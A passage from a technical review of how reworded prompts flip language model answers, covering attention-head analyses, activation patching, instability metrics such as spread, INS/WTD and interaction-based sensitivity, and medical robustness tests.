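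In the last row, which is the most informative for the question of rewording, attention again went only to the fact, but the score was as low as when the fact was hidden. Michalak and Abreu noticed that the normal weights start with a sharp peak on the token the model has to write next, and they suspect that this peak moves through the text of the fact as the answer proceeds. Equal weights remove the peak. The total attention a fact receives is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can use it, although they say that they did not examine this condition thoroughly.

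The experiment used one needle and 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. The model's attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens, which may explain part of the low starting score. The interventions were also far more drastic than the effect of an edit. If a rewording lowers the attention weight on "penicillin" from 0.6 to 0.5, the model can still read the allergy line.

### Heads that attend to a fact without using it

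Researchers disagreed about how much attention weights explain long before they studied retrieval heads. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined text classifiers with a single attention layer and found that very different attention weights often led to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that weights constructed separately for each input are weak evidence about how a trained model works, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects from an explanation. The classifiers were small recurrent networks, so neither result carries over directly to models with hundreds of heads.

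For those, Gema and colleagues made the objection precise. They calculate how much a head contributes to the answer from one position in the prompt:

contribution = α · (u · Wv)

Here α is the attention weight on that position, v is its value vector, W is the matrix that converts the head's result into an update of the model's vector, and u is the vector for the answer token. If Wv is perpendicular to u, the contribution is zero, however high the weight. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One has a weight of 0.30 and contributes almost nothing, while the other has a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3. An edit could halve the first head's attention without affecting the answer.

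To test how much this matters, they ranked heads by contribution and again by attention alone, keeping the rest of the method unchanged, and then neutralised the top heads. In Qwen3-32B, neutralising 50 heads chosen by contribution lowered the score on NoLiMa's questions to 0.08, compared with 0.35 for heads chosen by attention. Two other models gave similar results, and in two more the two rankings lowered the score by about the same amount. In Gemma-3-27B, neutralising 20 heads chosen by attention lowered the score more, to 0.12, compared with 0.37 for 20 chosen by contribution. Attention weights therefore help identify which heads matter, but not reliably.

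Gema and colleagues tested whether neutralising any heads that push toward the right answer would lower the score, even if those heads retrieve nothing. They neutralised heads that push just as strongly toward the right answer but draw on other parts of the prompt, and the score stayed about the same.

It is also uncertain which heads to watch. Bayram compared two ways of detecting retrieval heads. One records whether a head's highest attention weight falls on the needle just before the answer begins, and the other measures how much attention the head directs from the correct answer's tokens to the needle. The two methods agreed on only 22% of the heads that either one found in Qwen2.5-7B, and on 47% in OLMo-2-7B.

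Even details of the test prompt affect which heads make the list. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos, 2025) reports that the code for the original retrieval score placed a special start-of-text marker before the needle, which the published description didn't mention. Without the marker, the number of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.1 or more fell from 42 to 34. Two researchers could therefore study the same flip with different lists of heads and disagree about whether attention to the fact had moved. Heads on different lists may still serve the same function, since several heads can fetch the same fact and each detector may find different ones.

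### Do heads keep their roles when the wording changes?

If different heads retrieved the fact after a rewording, attention in the original heads could fall without harming the answer. In one well-known case, however, the same head remained important. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", which it should continue with "Anna". Munigety ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in the names and copied the output of single heads from one run into the other. Copying the output of one head in layer 9 was enough to shift the model's preference between the two names completely, with a score of 1.02, where 1 means the whole difference. With reworded sentences, the same head's score was 0.96.

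GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, preferred the right name on every prompt in the standard test, so there were no flips to explain. Munigety also looked at "features", patterns in the model's hidden vectors that respond to particular names. After the prompts changed, the features often responded as before, but removing them had much less effect on the answer. A component can therefore respond the same way to both wordings but affect the answer less under one of them.

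Another study casts doubt on how researchers assign roles to heads. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined heads involved in tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head was important for adding and subtracting clock times, and its output contained readable information about the task. After Quirke switched the head off, restoring its normal output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from this evidence that the head selects the operation.

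Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from another subtraction problem, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt and not the instruction to add. None of the heads tested passed, although the full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none of them involved recalling facts. Copying a head's output from one wording into another can therefore repair a flipped answer without showing that the head carries the fact.

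### Experiments on answers that changed

Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and collected the flips, meaning questions that the models got right only without the cue. They then used activation patching, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads at the end of the prompt with those from the run without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the flips, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

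This is strong evidence that the cue's effect passes through a few heads. It is weaker evidence about attention weights, because a head's output also depends on its value vectors. The copied outputs came from a run that was about to give the right answer, so they may have inserted that answer directly instead of undoing what the cue had disturbed.

A second experiment by Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of the attention weights, but it compared two training stages of a model instead of two prompts. The later stage was more easily swayed by cues. When they swapped only the attention weights in six middle layers, each version moved 61% to 73% of the way toward the other's response to the cue. The prompts still don't represent rewording well, because "I think the answer is B" adds a claim that a reader might reasonably consider.

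Singha Roy and colleagues studied a different kind of flip. Llama-3.1-8B answered a needle question correctly and then had to reply yes or no to "Are you sure about your previous answer?" Without masking, it said no in 85 of 400 cases. Masking up to 30 of the top retrieval heads made it say no more often, but so did masking the same number of random heads. They conclude that retrieval heads are not responsible for keeping the model's answer stable.

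Researchers identified attention heads that attended strongly to "yes" or "no" when the model wrongly abandoned its answer. On a new set of needles, masking five of these heads raised the share of answers the model stood by from 67.5% to 82.5%, but masking 20 lowered it to 54.0%. On other question sets, masking also made the model stand by its wrong answers slightly more often, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency to say yes.

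The follow-up question doesn't require the model to produce the fact again, so the retrieval heads may have contributed little to the answer. A paraphrase makes the model find the fact from a new starting point, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment does show that an answer can change even though the model has just retrieved the right fact.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about attention. Models read dialogues in which a user's preference changes several times, then had to give the latest one. In one experiment, the dialogues included a remark that an earlier preference was no longer current. Moving that remark closer to the question barely changes the dialogue's meaning, since the remark is clearly marked as history. Yet with all other messages unchanged, the move raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to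 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either arrangement.

Several findings point to attention. When Qwen gave an outdated answer, a simple classifier reading the model's last hidden vector still gave the current value an average probability of 85%, so the information had reached the end of the computation. Guo and colleagues also found that, of the attention going to outdated and current values, the share going to outdated ones was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model failed.

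They then tested whether the shift in attention caused the failures, using 120 prompts that Qwen had failed. They renamed the variables in the earlier entries of each prompt, so that those entries concerned other variables, to produce a version that Qwen answered correctly. Copying the keys of the outdated values from the successful run into the failed one closed 49% of the gap in final scores between the current value and the outdated one. Keys affect the output only through attention, so attention to the outdated values accounted for a large part of these failures. Copying the keys of the current value instead widened the gap by 21%.

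Unlike moving the remark, however, the renaming changes the prompt's meaning. The component test also used synthetic lists of updates, not the dialogues. Guo and colleagues therefore measured an edit's effect in one experiment and the role of attention in another, so the link between them remains an inference.

### Failures despite successful retrieval

Long prompts seem to provide a counterexample. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports that accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when models could retrieve everything they needed. The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, placed them at opposite ends of the prompt, and filled the space between with essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of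 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

To remove distraction altogether, the experimenters masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but accuracy still fell. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on school maths problems dropped from 86.1% to 66.5%, and its score on adding three of 50 listed numbers dropped from 97% to 47%. Mistral-7B's scores on the same tasks fell from 64.5% to 49.4% and from 66% to 32%. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o's score fell by no more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks.

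Masking stops the filler from competing for attention, but attention can still shift. The question was still 30,000 positions further from the evidence, and in these models the attention score depends on distance. The question's own tokens also compete with the evidence, and they were no further away than before. Another test kept the evidence next to the question and put blank space before both. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, but in this test the models could attend to the blanks.

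In these models, other tokens and their distance affect a token's vector only through attention, so any effect of length must start as a change in attention. The model could still give the evidence as much total attention as before but mix its parts in the wrong proportions, which would matter more for adding three numbers than for copying text one token at a time. The results therefore show that a model can fail even when it can find the evidence, but they don't show whether shifted attention causes the failure.

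The experimenters also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant text, then answers from that text alone in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a standard test with long documents. The method works only if the model can find the relevant text.

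Changing the layout can also cause an error that appears outside attention. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models to count the word "apple" in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when spaces separated the words and 10 when commas did. A simple formula could recover the correct count from the hidden vectors even when the answer was wrong, and the wrong number became the leading prediction at a late feed-forward layer. Switching off that layer's feed-forward step changed the wrong answer, though not necessarily to the right one.

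Venkatesh concludes that attention doesn't explain the failure, because attention was spread about equally over the ten apples and over a list in which a banana replaced one apple. That comparison can't support the conclusion, because it doesn't involve the separator and every model also miscounted the list with the banana when spaces separated the items. Neither this study nor the earlier study of 30 separators compared attention weights between the two layouts.

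Attention may also carry only part of a disturbance. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), researchers disturbed hidden vectors in Pythia-410M, a small research model, and then restored the original outputs of the attention steps. This undid 28.4% of the damage when the disturbance had changed the vectors' direction and 15.2% when it had changed their length. The disturbances were artificial, so the percentages may be quite different for real edits to the input.

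### Testing all three claims together

One experiment could test the whole explanation on a single set of flips. Researchers would run each question in its original and edited wording and record the attention to the fact. They would then create two mixed runs, one with the attention weights from the edited run and everything else from the original, and one the other way round. Each flip would fall into one of four groups:

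| Edited attention, original content | Original attention, edited content | Cause of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The change in attention |
| Right | Wrong | The other changes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either is enough |
| Right | Right | Only the combination |

All three claims hold for flips in the top row, provided attention to the fact also fell. To show that the mixing itself does no harm, the experiment would also need to apply the same treatment to questions that did not flip and to random heads.

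Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, ran both mixed conditions, using school maths problems with typing errors in a tenth of the words. Typing errors drew attention to the damaged words, often more than those words' share of the prompt. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" barely affected attention or accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then restored the original attention, the original token vectors, or both, on 100 problems per condition. The table converts their results into percentage points of accuracy:

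| Model | Loss from typing errors | Original attention restored | Original tokens restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy further in all four models, and the drop was statistically clear in all but Mistral. Restoring the tokens alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typing errors damage attention and content together, and that attending to the right position doesn't help if the token there is still wrong. These results are closest to the row of the table in which either change is enough to cause the failure.

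Their other results fit this reading. When they reduced attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell by as much as 31 points, presumably because the model needs the fragments of a misspelt word to identify the intended word. The amount of displaced attention also predicted the loss of accuracy poorly. In Llama, typing errors displaced less attention in maths problems than in yes-or-no questions about a passage, but reduced accuracy on the maths problems several times as much.

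The experiment still doesn't show whether shifted attention causes recall to fail. Restoring both the tokens and the attention should bring a model almost back to its score on the original prompt, yet even Llama regained only 24 of the 34 points it had lost, and Qwen got worse. The procedure has to match up token sequences of different lengths and probably does some damage itself, which would also affect the condition with only attention restored. Most of the failures also involved numbers. If a typing error turns 12 into 21, the problem has changed, and correcting the attention can't bring back the 12. The loss from typing errors was also unstable, since at the same error rate keyboard slips lowered Llama's score by 18 points on one set of maths problems and by only 5 on another.

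An experiment on fact recall could avoid the worst of these problems. If the allergy record comes first and the edit replaces one token of the question with another, such as "drug" with "medication" (assuming each is a single token), the two prompts line up exactly and the record's keys and values are identical in both runs. Researchers could then swap the attention that the question's tokens and the answer position give to the record, without changing the content being fetched. None of the studies above did this with flips in context recall. The design would need more work for stored recall, because no line in the prompt contains the fact and the attention of interest is divided between the subject and the words that name the relation.

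## How is the instability measured, and how large is it?

To measure instability, researchers ask a model each question many times as written and many times after an edit, then compare how often it answers correctly. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models this way in *The Illusion of Robustness* and found that placing meaningless text before a question changed the chance of a right answer by about 1 to 14 percentage points on average. Among the 10% of questions with the largest losses, the average loss reached 53 points in one model. Overall accuracy often hardly changed, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

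### A protocol for testing a model

Suppose the clinic wants to know how stable its model is before nurses rely on it. A sound test would go like this:

1. Choose a few hundred questions with one undisputed answer each. For context recall, the fact must be in the prompt, and the model should fail without it. For stored recall, the prompt must not contain the fact.
2. Write edited versions with one change at a time, and check that each keeps the meaning.
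3. Ask every version of every question many times, with the same settings.
4. Work out the share of right answers for each question separately.
5. Ask the unedited questions a second time, just as often, and treat the repeats as if they were another edit. The instability they show is the noise floor.

For the second step, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM program with a catalogue of 68 edits, from doubled spaces and title case to paraphrases. It applies one edit per call, so two studies that name the same edit use the same one. Tran had another language model judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same. The judge accepted every pair with a layout change, but only 74% of those with word-level edits such as typing errors and split words. It accepted 15% of pairs with edits designed to change the content. To check whether the judge was simply accepting texts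 that looked alike, Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, and found that this was only weakly related to the verdicts.

Such a judge can't replace a human reader, though. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

The fifth step matters most when a model's answers vary even if the prompt stays the same. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on 198 portraits, after showing them a few labelled practice examples. Swapping the practice examples changed 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers and 11.4% of GPT-5.5's, compared with just under 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL. Most of the change in the OpenAI models was noise, since the swap changed only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many answers as repeating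 the same prompt did. For the other two models, the ratio was 3.4 to 4.5. After subtracting the noise, the swap accounts for about two or three percentage points in the OpenAI models and about five in the others, so the OpenAI models were less sensitive to the swap even though more of their answers changed.

The number of repeats determines how small an effect a test can detect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a researcher collects 20 answers to each of two identical prompts, the two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. If the model always answers correctly, the rates won't differ.

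### Spread and the worst wording

The spread comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. For a set of equivalent formats it is

spread = highest accuracy under any format − lowest accuracy under any format

They wrote a grammar to produce equivalent formats. A prompt with the fields "Passage:" and "Answer:" has a separator after each field name and a divider between the fields. The grammar varies the separators, spaces, capitals and numbering (such as "(A)" or "[A]") but never the words, so there is little doubt that the prompts mean the same thing. Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so their program, FormatSpread, tests formats on small batches of questions. It uses half its computation to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and tests the formats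 that look promising on more questions.

With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 and the largest was 56. Testing more formats can widen a spread but not narrow it, so a spread is hard to interpret without the number of formats tested. The format could also change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another. Su and colleagues found similar spreads in newer models when they changed only the separator.

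Whether the average or the worst case matters depends on who chooses the wording. Suppose the clinic's model has these chances of answering the allergy question correctly in five wordings: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40. If the clinic writes the question into its software, it can pick the first wording and expect one failure in a hundred. If nurses type the question themselves and use all five equally often, they can expect the average accuracy of 0.86. But if a software supplier chooses the wording without testing it, the software may always use the fifth. Someone who wants the model to fail would choose the fifth or search for something worse. Sclar and colleagues tested only formats that a well-meaning user might write, so a hostile user might push accuracy below their lowest scores.

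A spread also misses some of the risk because it compares only total scores. If a model fails on a different 5% of the questions under each of ten wordings, it scores 95% with every wording and the spread is zero. But someone who can choose the wording for each question can make the model fail on half of them.

### Measuring disagreement without an answer key

The spread requires the right answers, which a clinic may not have for thousands of records. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a measure that doesn't. They ask a model to sort a text into one of C classes under many wordings of the instructions, then average the probabilities it gives to each class. If p(y) is the average for class y, then

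sensitivity = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

Sensitivity is the entropy of the averaged prediction divided by its largest possible value. In the allergy example, which has two possible answers, the sensitivity is 0.47 if 27 of 30 wordings get "penicillin" and three get "none". It would be 1 for an even split and 0 if every wording got the same answer, even a wrong one.

Their second measure, consistency, compares two texts, x and x′, that belong to the same class:

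consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

It differs from ParaRel's pairwise consistency, which compares answers to the same question. A low value here means rewording affects similar texts differently, so a single correction to the prompt is unlikely to help all of them.

Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find a fault in a prompt. Llama-3-70B classified questions by the type of answer they ask for, under 30 wordings of the instructions. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?", and the model classified them correctly only 51% of the time. After the researchers added a sentence explaining that dates belong to the class "Number", accuracy on these questions rose to 86%. The original instructions had left unclear which class dates belonged to, and this caused some of the instability. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between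 instability caused by unclear instructions and instability caused by a model misinterpreting clear ones.

Both measures need a fixed list of classes. To use them for facts in general, a researcher would first have to group answers that state the same fact, such as "penicillin" and "the patient is allergic to penicillin".

Simpler measures count disagreements. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) takes four versions of each prompt, compares the answers in all six pairs, and reports the share of pairs that differ. It uses this rate only as a secondary check, because the rate depends on how a program extracts the answer and misses changes in confidence that leave the top answer in place. Its main measure is the drop in the log probability of the right answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports separately how often taking the majority answer across paraphrases makes a correct answer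 wrong and how often it makes a wrong answer correct. A single combined rate would not show whether the changes were mostly harmful or mostly lucky.

### How accuracy hides flips

A model can give many different answers after an edit and keep exactly the same accuracy. Take 100 questions. After an edit, five of them lose 0.6 in the chance of a right answer, five gain 0.6, and 90 stay as they were. Accuracy doesn't change, because the gains and losses add up to zero. Zhang and colleagues use two measures that reveal the difference. Let Δᵢ be the change in the chance of a right answer to question i, among N questions:

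INS = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

WTD = −(average of Δᵢ over the tenth of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

Instability (INS) is the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. In the example it is 10 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.06. Worst-tail Degradation (WTD) is the average loss over the ten questions with the worst changes. Five of these lost 0.6 and five didn't change, so WTD is 5 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.30. WTD is more alarming for a clinic, because it measures how much worse the system became for patients it used to work for.

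Tran reports a real case of this kind. On a set of school science questions, swapping easily confused words barely changed the accuracy of any model tested, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

Accuracy falls when an input change turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two models with 7 billion parameters by 6 to 10 points. One reason may be that an accurate model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. For a model that is right on 90% of the questions, the ratio is nine to one, so even changes that flip answers at random would tend to lower its score.

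### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang and colleagues left their questions unchanged but placed random strings of three to eight letters before them, so that nothing in the added text could help with the answer or contradict it. Each text was 10,000 tokens long by default. For every question, they collected 20 answers without added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and the others ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

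The questions came from four tests, with up to 500 from each. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam mostly need specialist knowledge and reasoning. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, so it tests stored recall. None of the four tests context recall, since the prompt never contains the fact in question. The table gives the largest values for each model on any of the four tests, followed by the values for SimpleQA alone, all in percentage points:

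| Model | Largest change in accuracy | Highest INS | Highest WTD | INS on SimpleQA | WTD on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
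| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

Accuracy can hide instability, most clearly in GPT-5.5. Its accuracy never moved by more than 0.9 points, but on GPQA the average question moved by 4.9 points and the worst tenth lost 12.2. Accuracy hides less for some other models. DeepSeek's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by 5.9 points and Gemini's on GPQA rose by 8.5, so an ordinary test would have shown both changes. A low INS can also mean that a model had few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it initially answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly.

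The values in the table are what Zhang and colleagues measured minus an estimated noise floor. INS uses absolute changes, which can't be negative, so chance differences between two sets of 20 answers raise it instead of cancelling out. Chance also raises WTD, because some questions fall in the worst tenth through bad luck. To estimate the noise floor, they drew answers at random from the 20 given without added text and split them into a fake "before" group and a fake "after" group. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the resulting INS and WTD. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, subtracting the noise floor reduced INS from 9.5 to 4.9 and WTD from 28.9 to 12.2, so more than half of the apparent loss in the worst tenth was noise.

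This correction probably subtracts too much. Noise adds a lot to the measured change when a question didn't really change, but very little when a question lost 60 points, and the method subtracts the same floor in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that selects the worst tenth using half of the answers and measures the loss with the other half. It gave a higher WTD in 31 of 32 combinations of model and test. For Mistral on GPQA, it gave 61.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.0 to 74.8. The interval is wide because the worst tenth of that test is only 19 questions.

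### Each model has its own weak questions

Different models mostly got worse on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. When two models were compared on the 50 questions where each declined most, about eight questions were the same, and chance would give about five. Noise can't explain this lack of agreement, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers at random into two halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73.

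A clinic therefore can't apply a list of fragile questions from someone else's test to its own model. Looking for ambiguous questions wouldn't help either. Three other models rated how ambiguous each question was, and the ratings were unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's success rate changed.

GPT-5.4's answers tended to change somewhat more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without added text. The rank correlation between this uncertainty and the amount of change was 0.21, but uncertainty didn't predict whether the text would help or harm. The correlation was 0.66 in the raw data, but most of it disappeared when the researchers estimated uncertainty and change from separate answers, because chance variation in the same answers had affected both estimates. The remaining correlation fits the toy model of the softmax, in which answers change most easily near the tipping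 point, but it is weak support because any mechanism with a tipping point would produce the same pattern.

### Shorter texts and more reasoning

Ten thousand tokens of nonsense is not a small edit. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the MMLU-Pro test with texts of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and found that even ten tokens caused noticeable instability in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. WTD kept growing with length in GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens in GPT-5.5.

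The length of the text also influenced which questions were affected. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. The values for GPT-5.5 were 0.54 and 0.24. Results with long texts therefore poorly predict which questions a small edit would flip. Random web pages, random tokens and earlier questions with answers also caused instability in GPT-5.4 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, so the effect doesn't depend on the invented words.

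Reasoning reduced the instability. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to low sharply lowered both measures and nearly closed its gap with GPT-5.5, though going from medium to high did not lower WTD any further. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, so the researchers instructed it to work step by step. On MMLU-Pro, this cut INS from 4.3 to 1.3 and WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, where INS fell from 3.1 to 1.7 and WTD from 11.8 to 7.6. This may be because a model working step by step can notice an arithmetic slip more easily than a false fact. When GPT-5.4 got worse, 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, while 96% of those on SimpleQA were false facts.

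Zhang and colleagues do not trace any of these changes to attention, and they leave the mechanism to future work. They do argue that language models' tendency to favour words already in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because random strings share almost nothing with the questions or answers. Competition for attention seems an unlikely cause for the shortest texts, because ten tokens add little competition. Those tokens may instead change the vectors of the question's own tokens, which can attend to whatever comes before them.

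### Measuring the shift in attention

To find out whether an edit moved attention, a researcher has to look inside the model. The most direct measure is the total attention weight on the fact. For one head, at the position where the model is about to write the answer, it is

A = Σ weightⱼ, over all tokens j of the fact

The result depends on which heads the researcher includes and which token of the answer they measure at. The retrieval score is coarser because it records only whether a head's highest attention weight falls on the token being copied.

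A second option compares the two whole sets of weights, P before the edit and Q after it. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P ‖ M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) over all tokens. JS is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for two that share no tokens. *IHDec* (2026) uses JS rather than KL alone to compare a model's output probabilities, partly because JS treats both distributions alike and stays finite when one of them gives a token zero probability.

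A divergence measures how much attention moved but not whether it moved away from the fact. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the allergy line and 0.4 to one billing code. If an edit moves 0.1 from the allergy line to the code, JS is about 0.005. If an edit instead moves all of the 0.4 to another billing code, JS is 0.28, more than 50 times as large, even though the allergy line keeps its weight and only the first edit matters for recall. JS also ignores how far attention moves. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by multiplying the amount of weight moved by the distance it travels.

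Edits that add or remove tokens cause another problem, because they give P and Q different lengths. Researchers can avoid this by summing the weights over matching parts of the prompt, such as the question, the allergy line and the rest of the record.

A large shift in attention isn't necessarily harmful. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) measured changes in attention with both distances while models answered questions about pictures. One method reduced the changes and improved the score modestly, while another increased them and gave the best scores. *IHDec* cautions that a large divergence in a model's output after removing part of a prompt doesn't prove that the removed part influenced the answer, since the divergence may be due to the prompt's new length or to shifted positions.

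### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure instability in the way a model combines words. In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean "beginner", though neither does alone. To quantify such an effect, they hide words from the model and record v, the log odds it gives to the right answer. For a pair of words, the interaction is

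I = v(both visible) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither)

Larger groups of words follow the same pattern, with alternating signs. To compare two versions of a prompt, Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions and keep those whose size exceeds a threshold in at least one version. The Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average, over all of these, of

|I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2)

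where I₁ and I₂ are the values in the two versions. An unchanged interaction counts as 0 and one that reverses its sign counts as 2, the maximum.

One test question asks which animal does not lay eggs. Putting "Answers" and "Answer" in capitals in the prompt made a model switch from "dogs" to "chickens". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, which counts as an instability of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, an instability of 2. The capitals seem to have disrupted the model's handling of the negation.

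Across 50 open models and five layouts of each prompt, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. When the answer changed, about half of the interactions reversed their sign and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer did not change. Models with a higher IPS also gave the same answer less often across layouts. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had higher values than ordinary models. Larger models and models given worked examples in the prompt had lower values. Most of the improvement came from interactions between few words, which were already the most stable.

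The high values need some caution. IPS gives every interaction above the threshold the same weight, so a small one that drops from 0.11 to 0.01 counts as 1.67, although it barely affects the answer. The ranking of the models hardly depended on the threshold, but that doesn't show how much the instability matters. Qin and colleagues also point out that the interactions always add up exactly to the model's output. That is true of any function, because there are as many interactions as there are combinations of visible words, so it can't show that the model computes in this way. IPS is meant to reveal a model's inner logic, but it uses only output probabilities, so it can't show whether an attention head moved. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations is large. The 13-word egg question has 8,192 for each layout.

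Whether a model counts as more stable after further training can depend on the measure. Qin and colleagues found that almost all models trained to follow instructions had a lower IPS than the models they came from. Zhang and colleagues found that INS rose with further training, from 3.7 to 6.3 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 in Gemma-4-12B. The two groups used different models and edits, and a model may well learn to ignore the layout of a prompt without learning to ignore a thousand tokens of nonsense.

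### Tests in healthcare

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions each from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions, once with medical terms replaced by synonyms and once with the sentences restructured. GPT-3.5's response rate, the share of its responses that counted as valid, fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with restructured sentences. The other four models' rates fell by between two and six percentage points.

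The paper's conclusion calls these figures accuracy, but by the paper's own definition they measure whether a response was valid, not whether it was correct. Its other main scores measure how similar a response is to the correct answer. Alkaeed concedes that such scores can miss a negation, so "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" would get similar scores. Some of the edits also change the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". A model gave a wrong diagnosis after a sentence was restructured, and the paper attributes this to a disrupted attention mechanism without having measured attention. The results show that rewording had some effect on older models, but they give little indication of how often a diagnosis would change.

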